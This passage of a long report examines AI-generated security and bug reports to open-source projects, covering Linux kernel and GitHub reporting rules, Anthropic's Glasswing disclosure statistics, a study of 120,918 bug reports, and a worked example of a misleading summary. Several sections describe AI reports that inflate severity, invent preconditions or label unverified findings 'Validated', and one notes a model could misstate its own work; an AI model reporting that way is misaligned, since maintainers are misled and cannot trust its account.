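Asking reporters to shorten their reports also lets them choose what to cut, and they may not know the threat model. Tarreau says the kernel team sometimes replied, "trim this and repost it, it's too long we can't read it". A reporter who wants credit or a reward has a reason to keep the alarming consequence and drop the condition that makes it unlikely. An AI summary can drop the same condition, but the reviewer can still check the full report.

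Reporters also have to know the rules. The kernel's developers have tried to reach them through their AI tools by listing in the documentation what an assistant must do before it prepares a report: work on current code, confirm that the bug is real, write and build a fix, and find the right maintainers. Tarreau had noticed that AI tools were good at picking up changes to the documentation and that reporters mostly followed the instructions. But this approach only works if the reporter points the tool at the documentation. The kernel team may ignore a report that breaks the rules, although someone has to open it first. That person can quickly see that a report is too long, but may not be able to tell whether its reproducer was tested.

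Strict programmes can lose good reporters too. Shubham Shah, co-founder of the security firm Assetnote, complained that organisations were taking far longer to review legitimate reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes him as saying he could not see himself sending more original research to certain programmes he had contributed to for a decade. He said they failed to distinguish him from a researcher without any credibility. His complaint is more about delay and indiscriminate treatment than any particular rule, and GitHub's invitation-only programme, which came two months later, would address much of it. That programme is harder on newcomers, who get a quarter of what a member would for an excellent high-severity first finding.

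### After the rules

When Tarreau posted the final version, he credited Torvalds and Greg KH with the rule on public reports. He also proposed to make small improvements and "observe the effects". Neither the kernel team nor GitHub appears to have published a comparison of report lengths or review times before and after its rules.

Some later signs are discouraging. GitHub said in July that its queue was still growing, two months after it had asked for concise, validated reports. Reports to curl were still very long in October, despite Stenberg's summer guide for reporters. Kroah-Hartman complains in his slides that "the bots like to talk" and fill their patches with too much explanation. This doesn't prove that the rules failed, because without them the queues might have grown faster and the reports might have been even longer.

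Some of the kernel's load seems to have moved from reports to patches. At the end of August, networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches in one batch were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications driven by AI. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. The rules ask reporters to send a fix, so maintainers don't have to write one, but they still have to review it. Many of the AI-driven patches may have been unrelated to security reports, so this rule may not explain all of them. Kroah-Hartman has since refused AI-written patches for staging, the part of the kernel that holds unfinished drivers, unless they are legitimate security fixes.

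The developers are nevertheless fixing far more flaws than before. They fixed about 500 bugs with CVE numbers in each release through much of the Linux 6 series, and more than 1,500 in Linux 7.2. The team also now has access to several advanced AI models to help it review patches and filter out hallucinated results.

Removing code can also reduce the number of reports. In April, before the new rules, the developer Andrew Lunn proposed deleting nearly 28,000 lines of networking code for hardware that hardly anyone still used. AI and other automated tools kept finding defects in that code, and maintainers had to investigate each one. Kernel developers have since removed the FreeVxFS file system driver as well, after its maintainer said the code now served largely as material for automated bug checkers.

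## Anthropic's disclosure programme: findings arrive faster than outside reviewers can check them

Rules like the kernel's and GitHub's leave it to reporters to check their own findings. Anthropic, which has sent thousands of findings to open-source projects, has six outside security firms check some findings before it sends them. By November 2026, the firms had reviewed about one in six findings, and most of the reports Anthropic had sent to maintainers had not gone through the firms.

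Anthropic began searching open-source code in February 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it then considered too dangerous to release publicly. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations to find flaws in critical software. Much of what those partners fix in their own products never becomes public. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the work.

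### Two routes to a maintainer

A finding enters the programme as a candidate, which is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces. On the first route, one of the six firms reproduces the problem, decides whether the bug is real and rates its severity. If the bug is real, someone checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed new report for the maintainers. The maintainers still have to verify the claim themselves, but another person has already tested it.

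On the second route, Anthropic sends the finding straight to the maintainers without that check. In May it said that all such reports were sent at the maintainers' request, but in November it described a request as only one of the occasions for direct disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude had rated only 175 of the first 1,129 direct reports as high or critical, so most were less severe findings.

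OSS-Scanner, the service that sent curl its 45 findings, opened the direct route to any established project that applies and qualifies. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that projects had submitted 116 requests to join by the announcement on 8 October.

Anthropic (2026) publishes the programme's counts on a dashboard, most recently for 2 November. In the first version, dated 22 May, Anthropic (2026) used nearly the same categories, so the two can be set side by side:

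| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Average added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings (candidates) | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by the firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Judged valid by the firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) | 26 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 | 9 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| Reported in total | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged (the maintainer replied) | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
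| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the counts from 2 November.

### Ninety-one findings a day against 27 reviews

In the 164 days between the two dates, the programme added 14,947 findings and the firms reviewed 4,476, or about 30 for every 100 added. Because that rate was higher than the 8% of findings they had reviewed at the start, the share reviewed rose to 17%. The number of unreviewed findings also grew, from 21,119 to 31,590. To reduce that number, the firms would have to review findings faster than the programme adds them.

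At 27 reviews a day, the firms would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if Claude found nothing else. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, estimated in June that clearing it would take about 2.4 years. He based that estimate on how quickly reports were reaching maintainers, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

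The rate jumped above the average of 91 a day near the end of the period. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported just over 29,000 findings and about 6,000 reviews as of 8 October. Nearly 9,000 of the new findings must therefore have been added in the last few weeks, when the firms completed only a few hundred reviews.

Some of that jump may come from a change in what was counted. The May count covered only Mythos Preview, while the November count also includes other Claude models and findings dating back to November 2025. If Anthropic added older findings to the list, 91 a day overstates how quickly its models were finding new ones.

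The backlog of candidates also overstates the number of bugs still to fix. Some candidates are false or duplicates, and some bugs are gone before Anthropic reports them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 findings that maintainers had already patched. But reviewers still have to spend time on a candidate to discover that it needs no more work.

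Anthropic calls human triage and review "the rate limiting step". Its own counts show that findings also wait after review. The firms had judged 6,009 findings valid by November, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers by this route. The gap grew from 1,259 in May to 4,147. Some of the 4,147 are duplicates that don't need reporting, but Anthropic says many are real bugs it has not reported because of limited capacity. Maintainers' capacity is part of the problem, since in May some had asked Anthropic to slow down so that they could design patches. Hiring more firms would not help much if confirmed findings then had to wait for maintainers.

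### What 94.2% valid means

In April, before the dashboard existed, Anthropic published a smaller check in which security contractors rated the severity of 198 findings and agreed with Claude's rating on 89% of them. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie called this impressive but incomplete, because Anthropic had not said how often the model flagged sound code. Other researchers had found that models able to detect nearly every real bug also reported plausible flaws in code that was already patched. Schneier and Lie argued that without the rate of false alarms in the unfiltered output, nobody could tell whether the published successes were typical.

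The dashboard partly answers them by showing that the firms rejected 367 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or about 6%. But that is not the rate for unfiltered output, because the programme prioritises high- and critical-severity findings. As of May, Claude had rated about 92% of the reviewed findings high or critical, compared with 27% of all findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a similar warning from Echo, which sells software supply chain security, that the reviewed findings may have been the best ones.

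The limited evidence on minor findings suggests that most are valid. If Anthropic's May counts all cover the same reviews, the firms had also looked at about 148 findings that Claude rated medium or low, and judged 139 of them valid, or 94%. In curl's November batch, which no firm had reviewed and was almost entirely low severity, 41 of 45 findings described real problems, close to the 42 expected at a rate of 94.2%.

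Curl nevertheless accepted only five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, or 11.1%. Both rates can be right, because Anthropic's rate also counts duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those outside the project's threat model or in code that rarely runs. Anthropic counts these because the firms give their verdict before the maintainers have seen the report, and only the maintainers can say what they will fix.

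A firm checking the invented image library could build it with support for the old file format, open the crafted image, see the program crash, and record a valid finding. The maintainers might then reply that they support the old format only for files that users have made themselves, and treat the crash as an ordinary bug. The firm would have made no mistake, and the true positive rate would not change.

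Differences in definition don't explain everything. Garrity recalls an earlier set of five curl findings from Mythos Preview, of which Stenberg's team judged three to be false positives, one an ordinary bug and one a vulnerability. Cornelißen adds that the findings were labelled as confirmed when they arrived, that checking them took hours, and that the vulnerability was of low severity. Across both sets, 43 of 50 findings were real and six were vulnerabilities.

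Curl's 11% should not be applied to the whole programme, because most findings that the firms reviewed had much higher severity ratings, and maintainers have less reason to dispute that a serious flaw is a vulnerability. The dashboard doesn't give a confirmed-vulnerability rate, though it lists 733 identifiers issued for the programme's findings (230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories), only some of which are public so far. But one finding can have both kinds of identifier, and some maintainers ship a fix without publishing either.

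VulnCheck is more sceptical of the 94.2% in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By November Anthropic had marked 1,654 entries in its public ledger of findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419, and VulnCheck doubts that the rate accounts for them. Subtracting them all from the valid findings would lower the rate to about 62%. That figure is almost certainly too low, because the ledger also covers direct reports, which the firms never reviewed. But the objection is fair when counting the separate, new bugs the programme has found, because Anthropic's definition of the rate includes duplicates. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its products in the article, but Cornelißen checked its individual figures against the dashboard and found them correct.

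### Severity ratings fall as reviewers learn more

Anthropic has since published a much larger severity check, covering 1,868 findings. The firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88.0% of cases, and one within a single level of it in 97.9%. The agreement was uneven:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Firm gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 56% |
| High | 1,128 | 96% |
| Medium | 404 | 91% |
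| Low | 34 | 79% |

Most of the findings were rated high, where agreement was best, so the average agreement is higher than the agreement on critical findings. Claude rated 169 findings higher than the firm did and 56 lower. A maintainer who sorted a queue by Claude's ratings would rarely miss a serious flaw, but nearly half of the findings at the top would belong further down.

This sample is also selective. It contains only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and it favours serious ones, so a finding that a firm has downgraded from high to low is less likely to be included. The May figures, which covered every high or critical finding reviewed by then, were less favourable. The firms judged 90.6% of those findings valid but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. Claude's ratings may have improved since then, but the choice of findings could account for much of the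 difference.

Maintainers lower the ratings further. Garrity found that, among findings with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Echo compared Claude's ratings with the final ones for 27 findings that had CVE numbers, and only one of the eight that Claude had rated critical kept that rating.

In two of those cases, Claude missed facts that made the flaw less serious. Claude gave a critical rating to a flaw in Temporal Server, a system for running automated workflows, that let an attacker control workflows in other users' areas. The maintainers rated it low because the attacker's own area must already hold a privileged internal credential, and the attack reaches only workflows that the attacker knows about. Claude also rated a flaw in MinIO, a storage system, critical. The outside firm lowered the rating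 to high, and MinIO finally rated it medium. The attack needed a token that already gave the holder top-level access, and it only allowed reading.

Both bugs were real, but their ratings fell because of preconditions, which are hard to judge from source code alone. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply their own rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding. The MinIO case suggests that an outside firm can catch some, but not all, of the exaggeration. If Claude's original report had gone directly to the maintainers, they would have had to lower the rating by two levels themselves.

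### Whether direct reports remove the bottleneck

There is a good case for skipping the firms, since they reject only about six findings in 100. If a maintainer needed three hours for each of 100 reports, removing the six invalid ones would save 18 hours out of 300. The other 94 would be delayed by the firm's review, and the maintainer would then repeat much of the same checking. Outside review can save more time only if it makes those reports quicker to judge, by giving them tested instructions for reproducing the bug, a more realistic severity rating and clearer text.

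Some maintainers are happy to receive unreviewed findings. OpenSSL's Anton Arapov told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including the raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. The projects that asked to join OSS-Scanner presumably also thought they could use unreviewed findings.

But the firms also catch duplicates, and when Anthropic reports findings directly, that work falls to maintainers. Anthropic said it lowered its count of direct reports in its November update because many of them duplicated its other findings. In October it had put the number of unreviewed reports at nearly 5,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and a month later its dashboard showed 3,225. If both numbers count the same thing, roughly a third of the direct reports were duplicates or reports that Anthropic withdrew.

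Maintainers are also replying to a smaller share of reports. In May, they had responded to 91% of all the reports Anthropic had sent, and by November to 71%. The number without a reply rose from 145 to 1,452. Many of the unanswered reports may have been recent, and some maintainers fix a bug without answering, but the decline is consistent with reports now waiting on the projects rather than the firms.

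Patches are a better measure of what maintainers finish. Maintainers released about three a day over the period, while Anthropic sent 21 reports a day. The share of reported findings with a patch still doubled, from 6% to 12%. VulnCheck's lower figure of 217 fixes counts the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen explains that the dashboard's 629 also includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to Anthropic. Even 629 is probably too low, because Anthropic has to search for fixes released without a public advisory.

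Direct disclosure adds to the other reports that maintainers have to deal with. In August, the maintainer who writes the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland described a personal load of 20 to 40 reports a week, almost all written by AI and usually including three to five duplicates (*Triaging the AI Horde*, 2026). The open-source maintainer Filippo Valsorda (2026) questions whether such reports still deserve the priority that maintainers traditionally give them. Valsorda argues that models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and that maintainers can run them without waiting for a report.

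Bugs are fixed much faster when the organisation that finds them also repairs them. Anthropic said in May that companies using its Claude Security product had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day. It attributed the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code. These companies also have paid staff, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who have to go through coordinated disclosure.

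Cornelißen runs a small scanning project, KIberschutz, that checks every finding and attaches evidence a maintainer can follow before sending it, rather than reporting in bulk. Of its 120 findings in 15 projects, 80% now have a fix, compared with 12% of those Anthropic has reported. The comparison favours KIberschutz because it can choose how much it takes on, and the figures are Cornelißen's own. Anthropic also promises in its policy to agree on a pace that maintainers can sustain before it sends a project many findings. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic says it is discussing with third parties how to increase reviewing and patching substantially, and is working on reports that are easier to triage.

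Maintainers will soon have less time to act on reports that have passed human review. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), they will get 30 days instead of 90 before the company publishes a high or critical flaw, and 45 days for any other flaw, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027. Anthropic's reason is that different models increasingly find the same bugs, which is similar to the reason Torvalds gave for making AI-found kernel bugs public. The company acknowledges that the shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will keep including guidance and, where possible, a patch.

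These deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed. A maintainer can leave an OSS-Scanner report for months without Anthropic publishing it, unless the company later validates the finding and begins the disclosure period.

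## A study of 120,918 bug reports: more complete, but not more often valid

The curl and Anthropic figures each come from a single project or programme, and both concern suspected vulnerabilities. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared bug reports of all kinds across 101 open-source projects. Reports that involved AI contained more of the information maintainers need, but maintainers confirmed them no more often.

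### How the researchers sorted the reports

Liu and colleagues collected 120,918 public bug reports from January 2024 to September 2026 and identified AI involvement in 3,000 of them, or 2.5%. They call 2,508 of these AI-assisted, meaning that a person found the bug and AI helped to investigate it or write it up. Another 396 were AI-discovered, meaning that AI found the bug. They only suspected AI involvement in the remaining 96.

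AI's share of reports grew from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026. AI-discovered reports went from 23 in all of 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026. Yet the total number of reports stayed fairly steady, while curl and the Linux kernel were receiving several times as many security reports as before. The data do not include private security reports. Most of the bugs in the study probably have little to do with security, since people ran into about 70% of the AI-assisted ones while using the software. A report counts as valid if a maintainer confirmed the bug, whether or not it was a vulnerability.

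The count also misses people who used AI and didn't mention it. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined 1,786 proposed code changes that maintainers had flagged as low-value AI output and found that only 14% of the contributors had disclosed using AI. People who send careless work have more reason to hide how they made it, so the disclosure rate for bug reports may be higher, but 3,000 is almost certainly too low. Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Developers and Generative AI*, add that developers may disclose AI use mainly where they consider it acceptable. Undisclosed AI reports end up in the comparison group, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

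Two language models labelled the reports, and people settled only the cases where the models disagreed, so nobody would have caught a mistake that both models made. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Labelling bug reports is a different task, but two models can easily agree on a wrong label.

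Liu and colleagues compared AI-involved reports only with other reports to the same project in the same quarter, then averaged the differences. This matters because AI-involved reports are mostly recent and concentrated in certain projects. For example, nearly half went to Python projects, which received less than a quarter of all reports. Among all reports with a clear verdict, maintainers confirmed 61% of the AI-involved ones and 51% of the others, but within the same project and quarter, the confirmation rate was 0.4 percentage points lower for AI-involved reports.

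### Complete reports that are still wrong

A report counted as highly complete if it covered seven things in enough detail for a maintainer to start investigating without major assumptions: a summary, the affected component, the conditions that trigger the bug, steps to reproduce it, the observed behaviour, the expected behaviour, and the software environment. A report could meet this standard even if the information in it was false. The figures below are unadjusted.

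| | AI-discovered | AI-assisted | All AI-involved | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly complete | 56.3% | 50.0% | 50.7% | 33.8% |
| Median length in characters | 2,854 | 2,529 | 2,573 | 1,636 |
| Confirmed as valid | 25.5% | 32.5% | 31.2% | 29.2% |
| Judged invalid | 12.1% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| No clear verdict | 62.4% | 47.0% | 48.8% | 43.0% |

After adjustment, AI-involved reports were 8.7 percentage points more likely to be highly complete, which is about half the difference in the table. They more often stated the expected behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug and the conditions that trigger it, but about a quarter still had no reproduction steps.

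The typical AI-involved report was 57% longer than the others. At six characters a word, it had roughly 430 words compared with 270, a difference that takes less than a minute to read. These reports are much shorter than the hundreds of lines that curl's reviewers face, and condensing them would save little time.

AI-involved reports contained more information, but maintainers did not confirm them more often. After adjustment, their confirmation rate was 1.6 percentage points lower than that of other reports (95% confidence interval: 3.8 points lower to 1.2 points higher), so a large difference in either direction is unlikely.

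More complete reports were valid more often. Among reports with a clear verdict, maintainers confirmed 60% of those with high completeness, 49% of those with medium completeness and 38% of those with low completeness. But AI-involved reports were only moderately more complete than the others. At the usual confirmation rate for each level, that difference would have raised validity by only about 1.5 percentage points, an increase the study could easily have missed. Finding no increase in validity therefore doesn't prove that the information AI adds is worthless. Completeness is still a poor guide for reviewers, since maintainers rejected nearly four in ten of the highly complete reports on which they reached a verdict.

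One rejected report, sent in January 2026 to Browser-use, a tool that lets AI control a web browser, shows how convincing a wrong report can look. It came from a scanner running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and contained ten findings, a statement that a review by several AI agents had already removed false positives, and an attack scenario labelled "Validated". The attack would work only if an outsider could change a web address in the code, but someone from the project replied that the address was a constant pointing to GitHub. The "critical" SQL injection that Contrast Security described was the same kind of mistake.

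By contrast, a report to OpenSSL in March took a few sentences to make one claim, that a check for missing encryption keys was backwards, so the function went ahead when it should have stopped. The reporter said they were not an expert on the processor involved and that Claude had found the bug. A maintainer recognised a copying error and promised a fix and a test.

A report can describe the code's behaviour correctly and still be invalid. Among the rejected AI-involved reports, 25% described behaviour that the developers intended, and 23% concerned something outside the project's scope, such as an unsupported version. Incorrect technical claims were 14 percentage points more common among rejected AI-discovered reports than among other rejected reports, but this comparison includes only 48 rejected AI-discovered reports.

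Language models also often miss invalid reports when given only the text. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, gave GPT-5 published vulnerability reports from HackerOne and asked whether each was valid. In the test set, GPT-5 correctly classified 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones. Many of the tested models' mistakes were on reports that described a plausible flaw outside the programme's scope. GPT-5 is now an old model, and in this test it had neither the code nor the programme's rules. An assistant also lacks this information when a reviewer gives it only the report and asks whether it is right.

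### Help with reproduction and help with writing

Liu and colleagues also used odds ratios to measure how different uses of AI were associated with report validity. A group's odds of validity are its number of valid reports divided by its number of invalid ones, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. A ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds.

| What AI helped with | Odds ratio for validity | 95% confidence interval |
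|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the bug and testing | 2.25 | 1.16 to 4.38 |
| Diagnosing the problem | 1.42 | 1.07 to 1.87 |
| Recommending a fix | 1.36 | 1.02 to 1.82 |
| Writing the report | 1.05 | 0.78 to 1.41 |

If half the reports in one group were valid, an odds ratio of 2.25 would mean that 69% were valid in the other group, and a ratio of 1.05 would mean 51%. The ratios for reproduction and diagnosis remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many factors at once, but the ratio for fixes narrowly missed significance.

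The intervals for reproduction and writing overlap, so the difference between the two tasks may be smaller than it looks. Only about one in eight AI-assisted reports with an identifiable task used AI for reproduction, while a third used it for writing.

The ratios also don't prove that AI's help with reproduction made the reports valid. Bugs that are easy to reproduce are easier for maintainers to confirm, whoever wrote the test, and careful reporters may be more likely to test. But testing probably does make reports more likely to be valid, because a reporter who cannot make a failure happen may decide not to send the report, and better wording would not give the reporter that warning.

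Reports that did not identify the affected component had lower odds of being valid (odds ratio 0.67), as did those without reproduction steps (0.83). A missing summary made practically no difference (1.02). A summary may still save a maintainer time, but its presence doesn't help predict whether the bug is real.

The researchers tested their own advice to reporters by submitting 53 bugs that AI had found through fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs to make it fail. They reran each reproducer on the latest version of the software, and colleagues checked the claims before submission. Maintainers had confirmed 37 of the bugs and rejected two by the time of writing.

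That is 95% of the reports with a clear verdict, compared with 73% for fuzzing reports in the main data. But the researchers had no comparison group of similar bugs reported without these checks. They also don't say how long the checks took, so it is unclear how much work the trial moved from maintainers to reporters.

### Real bugs with wrong explanations

Maintainers often confirmed a bug but disagreed with the report about its cause or fix. Within valid reports, they rejected or corrected 33% of the technical claims (specific statements about the bug's cause, behaviour, execution path or security impact) and 34% of the proposed fixes. A summary of a confirmed report can therefore repeat a wrong explanation of a real bug.

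These figures appear to cover all valid reports, including those that people wrote without AI, although Liu and colleagues treat them as a warning about AI's output. The figures may also make explanations look worse than they are, because maintainers have a reason to write when they disagree with a diagnosis but may simply fix the bug when they agree.

The researchers searched the reports for reproducers, technical claims and fixes that were explicitly AI-generated, and found 265 among 76,028. The rejection rates for claims and fixes are higher in the next table because it covers all reports, valid or not.

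| Material | AI-generated items | Rejected if AI-generated | Rejected otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducers | 34 | 23.5% | 5.1% |
| Technical claims | 148 | 59.5% | 54.7% |
| Proposed fixes | 83 | 54.2% | 49.8% |

The difference is by far the largest for reproducers, but the 23.5% comes from only eight rejections out of 34, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 40%. Even the lower end is above 5%, so AI-generated reproducers probably did fail more often, though the exact figure is unreliable. Reporters who label a reproducer as AI-generated may also be admitting that they haven't tested it, which would make these reproducers worse than those from people who tested theirs and didn't mention AI.

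Maintainers used 13 of the other 26 reproducers and asked for more information about the remaining 13. Most of the AI-generated reproducers were therefore not rejected, which is consistent with reports being valid more often when AI helped with reproduction. A bad reproducer is also easier to catch than a bad explanation, because it usually fails when someone runs it on the right version, while a report of a real crash can still give the wrong cause.

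A wrong suggested fix matters more if an AI assistant reads the report next. In *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) had AI agents try to repair 441 real bugs using the bug reports. In a second experiment, they removed one kind of information at a time from 65 particularly complete reports. Removing the suggested fix significantly reduced the agents' success, but removing the reproduction steps did not.

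The agents gained most from suggested fixes, which maintainers often reject, so the fixes evidently helped more than they hurt in that experiment. But developers had already fixed every bug in it, so the agents never had to decide whether a bug was real. A reviewer who has to decide that may want the assistant to test the reported failure before it reads the suggested fix.

### Fewer replies and more reports without a verdict

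Fewer than one in five AI-discovered reports received a reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Liu and colleagues also counted what maintainers did in their replies, such as asking for information, running a test or examining code. After adjustment, maintainers took 0.93 fewer of these actions on an AI-discovered report than on other reports, but 0.46 more on an AI-assisted one. These counts give only a rough idea of the workload because they don't include the time each action took.

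Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little reason to investigate a flaw that AI found by reading code if no user has run into it and nobody is available to answer questions, though they did not test this explanation. Alternatively, the mention of AI may put maintainers off. In an experiment reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), reviewers rated code no lower when its author had disclosed help from AI. But those reviewers were used to AI and knew that a person had used it as a tool, so they might have judged a report from an automated scanner differently.

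Maintainers closed 160 of the AI-discovered reports within 90 days. They gave no clear verdict on 96 of these, and 71 of the 96 had no follow-up comments. Some of those bugs may be real. Closing a report without investigating it keeps the queue short, but the reporter and other users still don't know whether the software is safe.

The share of AI-involved reports without a clear verdict rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in the first nine months of 2026. Among those with a verdict, the valid share rose by about 4.9 points per quarter. If maintainers increasingly left doubtful reports undecided, part of that rise would come from which reports received a verdict rather than from better reports. Recent reports have also had less time to receive a verdict, although the improvement remains when the researchers leave out the last quarter. Its upward direction fits what curl and the Linux kernel saw in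 2026.

AI-assisted reports were more complete, yet maintainers asked for more information on them slightly more often than on other reports. Liu and colleagues think maintainers had to find out what the person had seen and what the AI had only inferred. They advise projects to ask for the original failure first, with the version, the input and the relevant output, and to keep suspected causes and proposed fixes in a separate section. Reporters should label anything they have not verified as a hypothesis. If a summary merges the two sections, the maintainer has to ask again which parts someone observed.

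### What an AI assistant should write down

Maintainers have begun to use AI on the reports they receive. AI was involved in 0.07% of their replies in 2024 and 3.4% in the first nine months of 2026, reaching 6.9% in August. About two thirds of these replies came from bots, and five projects produced most of the 2026 total. The rest came from people who said they had used AI, so the true share is probably higher.

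Investigating code was the most common use, at 40% of the actions in these replies, followed by recommending fixes at 28% and reproducing or testing bugs at 16%. The researchers had no category for summarising, and their figures don't include maintainers who privately ask a model to condense a report and then reply in their own words.

Liu and colleagues recommend that bots that investigate reports record which commits they inspected (a commit is a saved state of the code), where the relevant code is, which commands they ran, what the tests showed, and which questions remain open. A maintainer can then repeat the decisive step without starting over. The advice would apply equally to company tools that investigate a report before anyone reads it.

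Suppose an assistant investigates the report on the invented image library and cannot reproduce the crash. That result alone seems like a reason to reject the report. If the record includes the build command, the maintainer can see that the assistant left out support for the old file format. The list of commits guards against a similar mistake, such as testing version 2.7 for a flaw that the report places in versions 2.1 to 2.6.

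The list of open questions is useful for claims the assistant could not test. In this example, an entry might read, "The crash is confirmed, but nobody has shown that an attacker can run code." The maintainer would then know which part of the severity rating still needs checking.

The researchers did not test this advice, because their trial with 53 reports covered only what reporters should do. A record also gives maintainers more text when they already have too much to read, although they need to open it only if they doubt the conclusion or want to repeat a test. The record would be more reliable if the software that runs the commands saved them automatically, since a model describing its work afterwards could omit a failed test or misstate what it ran.

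## How a summary of a vulnerability report goes wrong: a worked example

Some vulnerability reports depend on a condition that no real attacker could create, and a reviewer who reads only an AI summary may never learn about it.

### Preconditions invented for the sake of a finding

The post *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* (2026) describes this pattern. Its author, who blogs as defnull, is Marcel Hellkamp, according to Hellkamp's *Contact* page. He wrote Bottle, a framework for building web applications in Python, and gives four examples of reports he has received:

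- A web application serves files from a public folder. If the folder contains a link to `/etc/passwd`, the system's list of user accounts, an attacker may be able to read the list.
- A web framework lets applications add headers to their responses. If an application puts untrusted input into a header, and the server software forwards forbidden characters, an attacker can inject headers.
- A server loads signed cookies with a Python function that can run code. If the signing key leaks, an attacker can forge a cookie that runs code on the server.
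- An internal function fails on badly encoded text. The proof of concept calls the function directly, bypassing the safeguards that usually surround it.

The first three attacks can work only after someone places the link, ignores basic security practice or steals the key. The fourth report doesn't explain how the bad text would get past the safeguards. Hellkamp sees such reports most often when someone has asked a model to find vulnerabilities in software that has no obvious ones.

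Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a triage guide for the project behind Google's Chrome browser, lists the warning signs of an AI-written report. One is that the report gives an example of how code could call a function unsafely, but no example of Chromium doing so.

Under Hellkamp's three-point checklist, a reviewer asks for a proof of concept that shows the whole attack under realistic circumstances, or for a real example of how the precondition could arise. If the precondition is an insecure configuration or careless use, the reviewer checks whether the documentation is clear and the defaults are secure. If the precondition is an earlier breach, the reviewer judges the severity again without counting what the attacker already had.

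The cookie report is the most debatable of his examples. Someone with the signing key can already forge cookies, but running code on the server is usually worse. Hellkamp accepts that a genuine bug deserves a fix if it greatly increases the harm from another common bug, but he thinks a public issue is usually enough, without a CVE number.

### A long report about a harmless function

Suppose the invented image library also reads comments from image files, using this code:

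```c
/* src/comment.c, version 2.6 */
40  static void copy_comment(const uint8_t *src, size_t len)
41  {
42      char text[256];
43      memcpy(text, src, len);      /* copies len bytes, no check */
44      store_comment(text, len);
45  }
    ...
71  void read_comment(const uint8_t *src, size_t len)
72  {
73      if (len > 128)
74          len = 128;               /* cuts longer comments */
75      copy_comment(src, len);      /* the only call */
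76  }
```

A finder sends the maintainers a 300-line report. Most of it is background, and the case rests on four passages:

> [Line 8] `copy_comment()` in `src/comment.c`, version 2.6, copies an image's comment into a 256-byte buffer without checking its length. [Line 131] The buffer overflows if the caller passes more than 256 bytes. [Line 174] The file format allows comments of up to 65,535 bytes, and `img_open()` passes them on in full. Anyone who can send an image can therefore trigger the overflow. [Line 260] The attached program contains a copy of the function, calls it with 300 bytes, and crashes.

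All of this is true except line 174. When a program opens an image, the comment goes through `read_comment()`, which cuts it to 128 bytes. Because `copy_comment()` is `static`, only code in the same file can call it by name, and a search of that file finds one call, on line 75. No image can overflow the buffer, so the report does not describe a vulnerability. A careful maintainer might still add a check to `copy_comment()` in case someone later calls it from elsewhere.

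### The summary leaves out the condition

An AI assistant might condense the report like this:

> `copy_comment()` in `src/comment.c` (version 2.6) copies an image's comment into a 256-byte buffer without checking its length. The attached program crashes.

The reviewer opens the function, sees the unchecked copy on line 43, and concludes that an image with a long comment can overflow the buffer. They may start writing a patch and an advisory. Both sentences of the summary are true, but they omit a fact that the reviewer needs to judge the vulnerability. Adding "if the function's caller passes more than 256 bytes" would have given the reviewer a reason to look at the caller.

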